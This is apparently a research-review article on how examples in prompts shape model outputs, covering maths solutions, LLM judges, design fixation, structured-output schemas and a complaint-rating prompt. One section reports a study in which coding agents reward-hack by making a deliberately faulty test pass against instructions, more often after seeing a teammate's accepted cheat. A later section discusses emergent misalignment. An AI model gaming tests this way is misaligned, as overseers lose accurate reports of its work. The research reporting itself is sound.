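Mathstral, a model specialised in maths, scored over 11 points lower when its prompt included one example solution from the dataset, even with lenient scoring. It scored only 2 points lower when the example was a solution it had written itself. The losses show that Mathstral did not ignore the examples. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the loss to the effort of adapting to an unfamiliar style. Llama 3.1 8B gained almost 11 points from the dataset solution, but 14 from the instruction "Let's think step by step".

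Models also pick up the length of worked solutions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that, for models without instruction tuning, longer example solutions generally raised scores on a set of maths problems. On harder problems, examples could keep a model from reasoning for as long as it needed, so the developers left examples out of those tests.

### Steps taken from a similar problem

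*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found larger losses in tests of five reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. The models had up to 32 billion weights. For each test question, the prompt included the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000, with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points, and three lowered it by up to 35. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a loss of 6 points is about two problems. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three.

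Wang and colleagues describe two types of failure. In semantic misleading, the model treats the new problem as if it were identical to a similar-looking example and reuses the example's steps or conclusions. In strategy transfer failure, the example contains a useful method, but the model does not recognise it or applies it wrongly.

In one case, the model had to choose chairs from a row of 16 so that no chosen chair had chosen chairs on both sides. The example in the prompt had a rule against certain neighbours, and its solution listed each forbidden pair. The model could have used the same method by listing forbidden groups of three, but it assumed instead that no two chosen chairs could be adjacent. If eight chairs are to be chosen, for example, the real condition allows 2,907 selections and the wrong one only 9. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure to transfer the strategy, but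 the model also seems to have carried over the example's condition, so the two types of failure overlap.

Wang and colleagues' main case of semantic misleading is less convincing. The question was about eight-digit numbers that use the digits 1 to 8 and are divisible by 22. The example split the same digits into two groups, each summing to around 18, to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible. The model concluded that the digits in odd and even positions must each sum to 18. Wang and colleagues present this as a heuristic wrongly carried over from the example.

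But the conclusion is correct. Let A and B be the two sums. All eight digits add up to 36, and a number is divisible by 11 only if A − B is a multiple of 11:

A + B = 36, A − B = 0, ±11, ±22, …

Since A + B is even, A − B must be even too, which rules out a difference of 11. A difference of 22 would make the smaller sum 7, but the four smallest digits add up to 10. So A and B are both 18. The model may have copied this step from the example without working it out, but it still had to make the last digit even. A tester looking for reused steps has to check whether each one is also wrong for the new problem.

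Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Insight-to-Solve (I2S), in which the model doesn't see the example while it solves the new problem. The model first compares the example's question with the new one. It then uses this comparison and the example's solution to work out which techniques should carry over, and solves the new problem with only that analysis to help. A longer version, I2S+, also has the model revise its reasoning several times. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025. In a majority vote, the model solves the problem several times without examples, and its most common answer is taken as final.

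| Model | Direct answer | I2S | Vote of 3 | I2S+ | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 42.0% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.0% | 41.3% | 39.3% | 42.7% | 44.7% |

I2S helped, and GPT-4.1 gained even more, rising from 34% to 48%. But a vote among three answers, which uses the question as many times as I2S does, gave between a third and four fifths of that gain without any example. A vote among 32 answers did slightly better than I2S+ on AIME, though I2S+ was ahead on GPQA for two of the three models. Much of the improvement may therefore come from extra computation rather than the example.

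### Whether the two findings conflict

Cheng et al. and Wang et al. agree that worked solutions seldom help strong models, but disagree about whether the models ignore the examples or are misled by them. The different tests probably explain part of this disagreement. GSM8K is easy for recent models, so a misleading example is unlikely to cause many errors there, while AIME problems often depend on one unusual condition. The examples from DeepSeek-R1 were also much longer than ordinary worked solutions.

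An example can also change many answers while barely changing the average score. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered each of 279 difficult problems in two ways, with one small change that left the original method working and another that made it fail. Models were then given the original problem and its solution as an example. When the method still worked, nearly every model improved. When it didn't, the example corrected 24 to 40% of the errors that large commercial models had made without it, but made right answers wrong at a similar rate (18 to 40%). Most models gained less than 5 points. Small open models changed far fewer answers in either direction.

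So the example helped and harmed the large models more, but these effects nearly cancelled out in the average. Models also made similar mistakes with no example in the prompt. One altered problem asked for the probability that three speakers chosen from ten people at a round table sit next to each other, with the second speaker in the middle. The right answer was 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes gave 1/12, the answer to the original problem, which didn't require the second speaker to be in the middle. If the original problem had been in the prompt, this would have looked like copying from it. Tests of reasoning steps therefore need a baseline without the example, just as tests of urgency ratings do.

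Larger models can benefit from the kind of material that harmed smaller ones. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected the reasoning that an older Gemini model had written for 59,000 other problems and added the most relevant parts to the prompt. On AIME 2025 and 2026, accuracy rose from 86.7 to 91.7% for GPT-5, from 78.3 to 85.0% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 53.3 to 80.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding passages from a general collection of mathematical web pages lowered all three scores, so the gain did not come from simply adding text about maths.

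GPT-5's gain amounts to three problems out of 60, which is weak evidence. Gemini's gain is large but may have more than one cause. On one problem that Arabzadeh and colleagues describe in detail, all eight of Gemini's attempts without help stopped before reaching an answer. When given notes on typical mistakes, rewritten from the collected reasoning, Gemini solved the problem in seven of eight attempts. The notes may have supplied an idea, or they may have led the model to finish sooner.

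### Small gains and unrepresentative examples

In several other tests of recent models, examples made little difference. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 predicted which of two research ideas would be more successful. Adding three examples changed its accuracy from 57.7 to 57.9% at low reasoning effort, from 59.6 to 59.0% at medium and from 61.1 to 60.4% at high. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) reports that when models sorted texts into categories, four examples usually improved GPT-5.2's results by 1 to 3%, but often improved Qwen3 8B's by more than 10%.

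Strong models learn from examples when the task is unfamiliar. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), the prompt contained a sequence of fruit names that followed a hidden map, and the model had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. GPT-6.1 Terra got over 80% right after 32 examples, with its reasoning switched off. It did clearly worse when the researchers scrambled the sequence for the test question, so it was abstracting the map from the sequence, not just ruling out fruits that the examples had already used.

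Instructions can make examples less necessary. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, express the value of a description as a number of examples. If a prompt with n examples and a description leads to the same error as a prompt with n* examples alone, the description is worth

ESS = n* − n

examples, where ESS stands for effective sample size. They calculated this for an ideal reader who has to estimate five unknown coefficients in a formula. A precise and fully reliable description was worth about 106 examples before the reader had seen any. If there was a one-in-ten chance that the description belonged to a different task, its value dropped to 4.7. After 100 examples, it rose again to 83.5, because the examples had shown whether the description applied. Most of the language models they tested came close to this ideal only when they could reason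 before answering. Without reasoning, they made too little use of precise descriptions.

Even correct examples can do harm if they are unusual. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 labelled sentences and asked whether a new one was positive or negative. They then replaced some of these with versions such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", correctly labelled as negative. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell, in some cases below what the models achieved without examples. The researchers suggest the models treated the reversal of a positive word as part of the rule. If so, the models were abstracting here too, but from examples that don't represent the task. The company could cause the same problem by choosing only tricky complaints as examples.

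### A scored answer for an LLM judge

Graders often look at a few marked papers first to learn what a 6 looks like. An LLM judge can be given a scored reference for the same purpose, which is an answer to another question together with its score. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* tests this on 1,753 questions with four answers each, one of which is the best. The model used as the judge had scored the reference beforehand. It then scored each of the four answers from 1 to 10 in a separate call, and a question counted as correct only if the best answer scored higher than the other three.

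GPT-5.4 got 71.7% right without a reference. It got 72.4% with a good answer as the reference and 73.8% with a poor one. Showing one of each gave a similar gain, and a good answer from a different category of question also gave 72.4%. The 95% interval for the baseline is about 2 points either way, so the differences between these references mean little. Averaging eight scores for each answer raised accuracy to 81.5%, and no type of reference changed that by more than 0.2 points. Adding a one-sentence criterion suited to the category, such as whether the facts are correct, raised accuracy by 3.0 points with single scores and 2.1 points with averaged scores.

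This test can't measure the main benefit one would expect from a reference. If the reference raised all four scores by a point, the best answer would still come first and accuracy would stay the same. A reference is therefore of little use to someone who only wants to pick the best of several answers. It matters more when the score itself has consequences, for example if the company sends out only replies that score at least 7, or compares this month's average with last month's.

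In those cases, it helps if the judge's scores move towards the reference's scale, provided the reference's score is right. Here the judge had supplied that score, so the reference could make its scores more consistent but could not correct them if they were generally too high. To correct that, a person should score the reference. The company can then attach a 4 and an 8 to the same reference in different runs. If the judge's scores move with that number, it is using the reference to set its scale. If it gives exactly 4 or 8 more often to answers of very different quality, it is copying. By contrast, the prior scores in the tests by Kapetanovic and colleagues were random, so a model could not learn a scale from them.

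### Ideas and design fixation

When the task is to come up with something new, reusing even the general idea of an example can be a fault. Design fixation is the tendency of people who have seen an example to reuse its features in their own designs. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which product developers had fewer and less novel ideas after seeing existing products. In one from 2008, people borrowed from examples even after the experimenters had told them not to. One explanation is that an example brings certain ideas to mind and people later mistake them for their own. Another is that trying not to think of something can keep it in mind.

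Deng and colleagues looked for something similar in models by having GPT-4o propose ten fitness products one after another, with its earlier ideas still in its context. Early ideas narrowed the later ones. Giving each session the persona of a randomly chosen ordinary person made the sessions differ more from each other but narrowed the ideas within each session. The narrowing lessened when the researchers asked for ten short titles, then for changes to make the titles more different, and then for full descriptions. With both techniques in use, the model's ideas were more diverse than those of human participants.

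The model's own earlier ideas are only a partial substitute for supplied examples. They appear in the prompt in much the same way, but whatever made the model propose a smart kettlebell may also make it propose a smart jump rope, whether or not the first idea influences the second. A tester could separate that shared cause from the effect of the text by replacing the first idea in one session with the first idea from another. If the later ideas change to resemble the replacement, the text in the prompt is responsible.

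Other studies use the word "fixation" for repetitive output in general, which can occur without an example in the prompt. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 81 design tasks in several variants, using 25 prompt styles. Some prompts based on creativity methods led to more original ideas, but the ideas remained similar across models. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines fixation in AI as a restricted search that leads to repetitive results. The researchers observed ten novice designers who used ChatGPT and an image generator to design office chairs, and interviewed them about repetition in the results. Neither study measured the effect of including a sample design in the prompt.

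That effect should be measured against the general sameness of the model's ideas. As with the blue wheelbarrow in the complaint summaries, the sample should have a feature that the model rarely proposes, such as a hand-wound spring. In an invented example, this feature appears in 1% of ideas without the sample, 25% with it, and 9% when the prompt also says not to reuse the sample's features. The copy excess is then 24 percentage points, of which 8 remain despite the instruction. Those 8 points are the closest parallel to the 2008 human experiment.

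Counting features is safer than using software to score how similar two texts are. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37 because the wording differed. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Long and colleagues found that models also imitate the style of sample texts. A similarity score could therefore rise even if the model took no ideas from the sample.

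### Agents that see a teammate cheat

An example can also show how to behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong value, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, which is a form of reward hacking (getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading).

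In most of the 17 experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round. The record usually labelled code as accepted if it had passed the visible tests. Some agents also read a sentence explaining this label (the "acceptance sentence" in the table). Vaid planted a real agent's cheat in the record and varied what surrounded it. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

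| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, no acceptance sentence | 6% |
| Acceptance sentence, but no code | 44% |
| Cheat without label or acceptance sentence | 64% |
| Cheat labelled as accepted, no acceptance sentence | 81% |
| Cheat without label, with acceptance sentence | 88% |
| Cheat labelled as accepted, with acceptance sentence | 96% |
| Accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
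| Cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid considers two explanations: agents take the label as permission to cheat, or they learn a method from the code. The table supports both. The acceptance sentence raised cheating from 6% to 44% among agents that had seen no cheat, so they can't have learned the method from a teammate. Seeing the cheat without any sign that it had been accepted raised the rate to 64%. Agents may infer permission from a teammate's cheating even without a label, but that explains less well why a third of agents followed a cheat after a reviewer had rejected it.

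In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated when the record showed six honest teammates failing the test, compared with none when the record was empty.

In the terms used for the other tests, the agents that cheated in the first experiment abstracted a method from the example code and copied a way of behaving. They all wrote their own code rather than reproducing the example word for word, but they reused its central step by returning the value that the faulty test expected, when the instructions called for an honest failure or a report.

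A new problem is a better test of abstraction, because the old code doesn't help solve it. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next in 70% of cases, even though the record for the second problem was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. The example may not be the direct cause, because most agents that saw an accepted cheat probably cheated on the first problem themselves, and their own cheating was still in the conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty.

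The effect also varied between problems and models. In networks of 256 agents, an unlabelled cheat spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 9% cheated without an accepted cheat in the record and 86% cheated with one. Among GPT-5.6 Terra agents, the figures were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, so a model can understand an example of bad conduct without following it.

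### From one kind of bad conduct to others

Vaid's agents always faced another programming problem with another faulty test, so the results don't show whether such examples also make a model behave badly on other kinds of task. Further training on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

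Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this spread was stronger for prompts more similar to the training data. Before the harmful training, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the model's internal representation. After training, the distance and the harmfulness of the answers had an average correlation of −0.73. Changing only the format, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, reduced misaligned answers by about half on average.

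This looks more like generalising from similar cases than like adopting an evil character. But the evidence comes from changing a model's weights, and Li and colleagues found no such link with distance when a prompt told the model to play an evil persona. Examples in a prompt might act like either the weight changes or the persona instruction. To find out, a tester could put several dozen bad answers from one field in the prompt, ask questions increasingly far from that field, and compare the replies with those given after the same number of good answers in the same format. If only nearby questions got harmful replies, that would suggest a narrow pattern, while harmful replies at every distance would suggest that the examples had changed the model's conduct more generally.

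### Questionnaires about the model itself

Researchers sometimes have models rate statements about their own traits or preferences, and a format example can influence these ratings too. Suppose a questionnaire uses a scale from 1 to 5 and its format example contains a 4. With only five possible answers, the model will often answer 4 even when the example has no influence. There is also no clerk's rating to compare the answer with. The tester therefore has to vary the number in the example and measure how far the ratings move toward it, as with the urgency ratings.

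The usual way of scoring questionnaires can conceal that pull. Many contain reversed statements, such as "I avoid risks" next to "I enjoy taking risks", and the scorer converts a rating r on a reversed statement to 6 − r. If changing the example raises every rating by g, and a share p of the statements is reversed, the trait score changes by

(1 − p)·g − p·g = (1 − 2p)·g

Suppose an example raises the model's ratings by 0.5 on both normal and reverse-scored statements. If half the statements are reverse-scored, the trait score doesn't change. If a fifth are, the score rises by 0.3, and the model appears to have a slightly different personality. The tester should therefore look at the ratings before reverse-scoring. If they rise on both kinds of statement, the model is following the number in the example. If they rise on one kind and fall on the other, the example has changed how the model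 describes itself.

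## Writing examples that show the format without supplying the answer

Before looking for safer values, the company should check whether it needs a format example at all, since a model cannot copy a 73 that isn't in the prompt. The company could instead describe the two fields in a written schema, have the service enforce that schema, or both.

### Written schema, enforced schema or example

Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested schemas that were written in the prompt but not enforced. Nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions in three steps, and each step had its own schema. Software checked every reply. If a reply broke the schema, the software returned the error message and the model could try again, up to three times. The table gives the share of attempts, including retries, that failed.

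| Model | Failed attempts | Most common failure and its share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | Code fence around the JSON (73%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | Code fence around the JSON (61%) |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | Schema returned as the answer (73%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Text outside the length limits (64%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Identifier in the wrong form (67%) |
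| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | Identifier in the wrong form (86%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Text outside the length limits (77%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | Identifier in the wrong form (73%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Identifier in the wrong form (89%) |

The prompt prohibited code fences, the pairs of markers that Markdown uses to set off code, but Claude Haiku 4.5 put one around each of its 475 first attempts. Software can easily remove a fence, but only 45% of Haiku's fenced replies were valid without it, mostly because the others also broke a length limit. Some of the limits were too tight. When Verma checked Sonnet 4.6's stored replies against a schema with higher limits, all 18 length failures passed.

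Verma tried two other prompts on Haiku. One repeated in capital letters the ban on fences. The other, which Verma calls few-shot, added the object `{"example_field": "example_value", "count": 3}` twice, once as a correct format and once inside a fence as an incorrect one. Fences appeared in 49% of attempts with the original prompt, 34% with the stricter wording and 25% with the examples. The failure rates were 65%, 52% and 50% respectively.

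These runs were small and did not use matched questions, so Verma draws no conclusion about which prompt is best. The counts suggest that the examples reduced fencing. With the original prompt, every first attempt had a fence. With the examples, Haiku completed 88 steps and produced 44 fenced replies, so at least half of its first attempts had no fence. The examples did not help with length. Counting violations hidden inside fences, 37% of attempts broke a length limit with the examples and 38% without them.

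Firm instructions may be enough for other models. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), Gemma 2 9B wrapped all 1,319 replies in code fences when a maths prompt named the JSON fields but did not mention fences. Explicit rules against code blocks and extra text, with no examples, raised its score from 0 to about 80%.

Enforcement solves most structural problems, but it doesn't make the values right. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models on extracting data from 995 emails. The first and last columns of the table count replies, and the middle two count errors within them.

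| Method | Fully correct replies | Wrong values or extra fields | Missing values or fields | Failed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema and example in the prompt | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| Enforced schema only | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
| Both | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

Adding enforcement to the schema and example nearly eliminated failed replies but did not increase the number of correct ones. Some of the extra wrong values must come from replies that previously contained no readable values, but not all of them can, because DeepSeek-R1 14B's fully correct replies fell from 433 to 364. The schema and the example always appeared together in these prompts, so the results don't show what the example contributed.

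For a form with two fields, the company should start with a written schema and turn on enforcement if tests show it doesn't make the ratings worse. It should also check the schema for sample values, because a model could copy them just as it could copy values from an example. In Verma's schema, the description of the identifier field contained "manchester_united".

### What to put in the fields

A typed placeholder, such as `<whole number from 0 to 100>`, shows the range of valid answers without a sample number that the model could copy. The prompt for an LLM judge in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) contains `<integer from 0 to 10>` and explains what 0 and 10 mean.

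The main risk is that the model returns the placeholder. Verma observed a similar error in the last of the three steps, where GPT-4o returned the schema instead of an answer in 29 of 70 first attempts and GPT-4o mini did so in 8 of 70. The GPT-5.6 models never did. This error does little harm if the software catches it, so the placeholder should be something the software will reject. For example, `<whole number from 0 to 100>` without quotation marks is not valid JSON. By contrast, a sample prompt in Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* (2025) fills a revenue field with "value with units" in quotation marks. If a model returned those words, software that accepts any text would store them as the company's revenue.

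A permitted answer makes a poor placeholder because software can't tell whether the model copied it or chose it. One prompt in *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) fills five personality scores with 0.0, which is also the lowest possible score. Another has the model label a conversation "conflict" or "nonconflict" and shows "conflict" in the label field. The paper's appendix states that such values only illustrate the format, but the prompts don't include that explanation. A judge prompt in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) shows a 5 as its sample rating on a scale from 1 to 10.

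*Several examples with spread-out values* keep any one number from dominating. But from ratings of 20, 50 and 80, a model may still infer that nothing falls below 20 and that ratings are multiples of ten. In Liu's test with animal names, models strongly favoured labels that appeared in the examples. Values such as 9, 38, 73 and 97 cover more of the scale and avoid round numbers. The company should also balance and shuffle the examples, as in any other test.

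The company could also *draw a new value for each call*. In the earlier invented results, the pull was 0.24, and a straight line through them puts the average rating at about 52.5 for an example value of 50. If the software draws values evenly from 0 to 100, the average therefore stays within a point of the baseline of 52, instead of rising by 6 points as it did with the fixed 73. The disadvantage is noise. The drawn values have a standard deviation of about 29, so they add variation with a standard deviation of

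0.24 × 29 ≈ 7 points

to the ratings, and identical complaints may get noticeably different ones. The draws must also cover both sides of the average so that high and low values cancel out, unlike the prior scores in the tests by Kapetanovic and colleagues, which were all low.

If the software records each drawn value, the company can calculate the pull from its ordinary traffic at any time. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes a discount for reusing the unchanged beginning of a prompt, so the changing example should come after the fixed instructions.

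*An example from another subject* shows the punctuation without putting anything in the real fields. With a library record such as `{"pages": 212, "shelf": "history"}`, an induction head would have no earlier `"urgency":` to continue from. But the model might copy the wrong field names, or the number might still influence its ratings. Verma's few-shot prompt used such an example. Fences, text length and identifiers account for all of its failures, so no unfenced reply had "example_field" in place of a required field. Verma did not score content, so it is unknown whether the sample's count of 3 affected how many items Haiku listed.

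Finally, *a note that the values are made up* is easy to add and can be combined with any of these options. The evidence for it is indirect and mixed. The label "Example:" greatly reduced the adoption of wrong answers in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, but the warning that Kapetanovic and colleagues tried was only partly effective. A note is therefore a useful addition to the other measures but a weak substitute for them.

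### What Anthropic and OpenAI advise

Anthropic's current guide calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. It recommends examples that closely match the real task and vary enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns. They should be inside `<example>` tags so that Claude can distinguish them from instructions.

The guide also says that a prompt's style may carry over into the answer, and that removing Markdown from the prompt can reduce Markdown in the reply. This carry-over can't explain Haiku's fences in Verma's study, because the original prompt contained none. Fences even became rarer when the prompt showed one as a bad example.

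Anthropic's 2025 post is more cautious, saying that examples aren't always necessary and that newer models attend very closely to the details of examples. It recommends starting with one example and adding more only if the output still isn't right. Starting with one makes sense for a writing style, but it is the riskiest choice for a numeric field, because there are no other values to offset the influence of the one shown.

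OpenAI's 2025 guide to GPT-4.1 warns that models can repeat sample phrases word for word, and recommends telling them to vary the wording. It also recommends that the rules state any important behaviour the examples show. Its sample customer-service prompt includes the phrases "Let me check that for you" and "I'll retrieve the latest details for you now". The model's reply, printed in the guide, combines them into "Let me check the latest details for you", which a search for exact copies would have missed.

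OpenAI's newer guides put less emphasis on examples. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe the desired result. The GPT-5.6 guide recommends removing repeated examples and keeping those that express a product requirement or correct a measured weakness. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and used 41 to 66% fewer tokens. OpenAI doesn't report how much of this came from removing examples rather than instructions or tool descriptions.

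OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives no advice on examples, but it says that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to information in its context and may reuse phrases across sessions, so the older warning about sample phrases is still worth following. All of this advice comes from the companies' guides, which give no test results for their claims about examples apart from the figures for leaner prompts.

### The complaint prompt in three steps

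The company's original prompt might read:

```
Rate the urgency of this complaint and name the team that should handle it.
Answer in JSON like this: {"urgency": 73, "team": "billing"}

{text}
```

The first step is to replace the values with typed placeholders and rule out extra text:

```
Rate the urgency of the complaint below and name the team that should handle it.
Return one JSON object and nothing else, without a code block:
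{"urgency": <whole number from 0 to 100>, "team": <"billing", "shipping" or "returns">}

Complaint: {complaint_text}
```

The new name `{complaint_text}` follows a recommendation by Mao and colleagues, who found vague names such as "text" in many templates. The name helps the people who maintain the prompt. The model never sees it, because the software replaces it with the complaint.

The second step is to explain the scale, which the 73 never did:

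```
0 means that nobody needs to reply. 50 means that the customer should hear from us
within two days. 100 means that someone could get hurt today.
```

These three numbers could attract ratings too, so the tester should check whether 0, 50 and 100 become more common.

The third step is necessary only if the ratings still differ too much from those of the clerks. It adds real complaints with the clerks' ratings:

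```
These examples show how our clerks use the scale:
<examples>
<example>
Complaint: The manual for my lamp has a page missing.
{"urgency": 9, "team": "shipping"}
</example>
<example>
Complaint: You charged my card twice for one order.
{"urgency": 73, "team": "billing"}
</example>
<example>
Complaint: My new heater smokes when I switch it on.
{"urgency": 97, "team": "returns"}
</example>
</examples>
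```

The score of 73 appears again, but the prompt now shows which complaint received it. This set still contains an accidental pattern, since the only complaint for the returns team is also the most urgent. The company should therefore rotate examples from a larger collection in which every team has both mild and urgent complaints.

### An acceptance test

Which prompt is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. To compare methods, Tenckhoff and colleagues give 10 points for a correct reply and subtract 1 for each wrong value, 2 for each missing value and 15 for a failed reply. With these weights, the totals in the table give a higher score when enforcement is added to the schema and example. If the penalty for a wrong value were more than about 4 points, the score would be higher without enforcement.

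The company can set its limits in a similar way. Suppose it accepts losses of $20 per 1,000 complaints from each kind of error. An unreadable reply costs $1 of a clerk's time, and a complaint in the wrong place in the queue costs $2. Dividing $20 by the cost of each error gives limits of 20 unreadable replies and 10 misplaced complaints per 1,000.

| Measure | Cost of one error | Errors allowed per 1,000 complaints | Limit |
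|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | $1 | 20 | At least 98% |
| Copy excess | $2 | 10 | At most 1 percentage point |
| Pull | $2 | 10 | At most 0.10 |

Calculating the limit for the pull takes two more steps. Suppose complaints rated 85 or higher get a reply the same day, and about 0.5% of complaints fall on each rating near that cutoff. Allowing 10 misplaced complaints per 1,000, or 1%, means the average rating may shift by at most 2 points. If the average rating in a set of examples can differ from the model's usual average by up to 20 points, the limit for the pull is 2/20, or 0.10.

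Prompts from the first two steps contain no sample answer, so they only have to pass the test of validity and agree well enough with the clerks. For the third prompt, changing the 73 to a 27 would no longer be a fair test, because it would misinform the model about the scale. The tester should instead run each complaint with two sets of correctly rated examples, one mostly mild and one mostly urgent. Both sets follow the same scale, so ideally the ratings would not change:

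pull = (mean with urgent set − mean with mild set) / (average rating in urgent set − average rating in mild set)

The copy excess is how much more often the model returns a set's exact ratings when that set is in the prompt than when the other set is.

A prompt should pass only if the whole 95% interval is within the limit. With 1,000 complaints, a prompt would pass with at most 11 unreadable replies. If the two sets' averages are 40 points apart and the differences between each complaint's two ratings have a standard deviation of 15, the margin of error for the pull is about 0.02. The measured pull must then be below about 0.08.

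Expensive errors can make the limits too strict to test. If misplacing a complaint cost $200 because some complaints are about smoking heaters, the limit for the copy excess would be 0.01 percentage points, and testing whether a prompt met that limit would take tens of thousands of complaints. The company should then leave sample ratings out of the prompt and have a person check for dangerous products.
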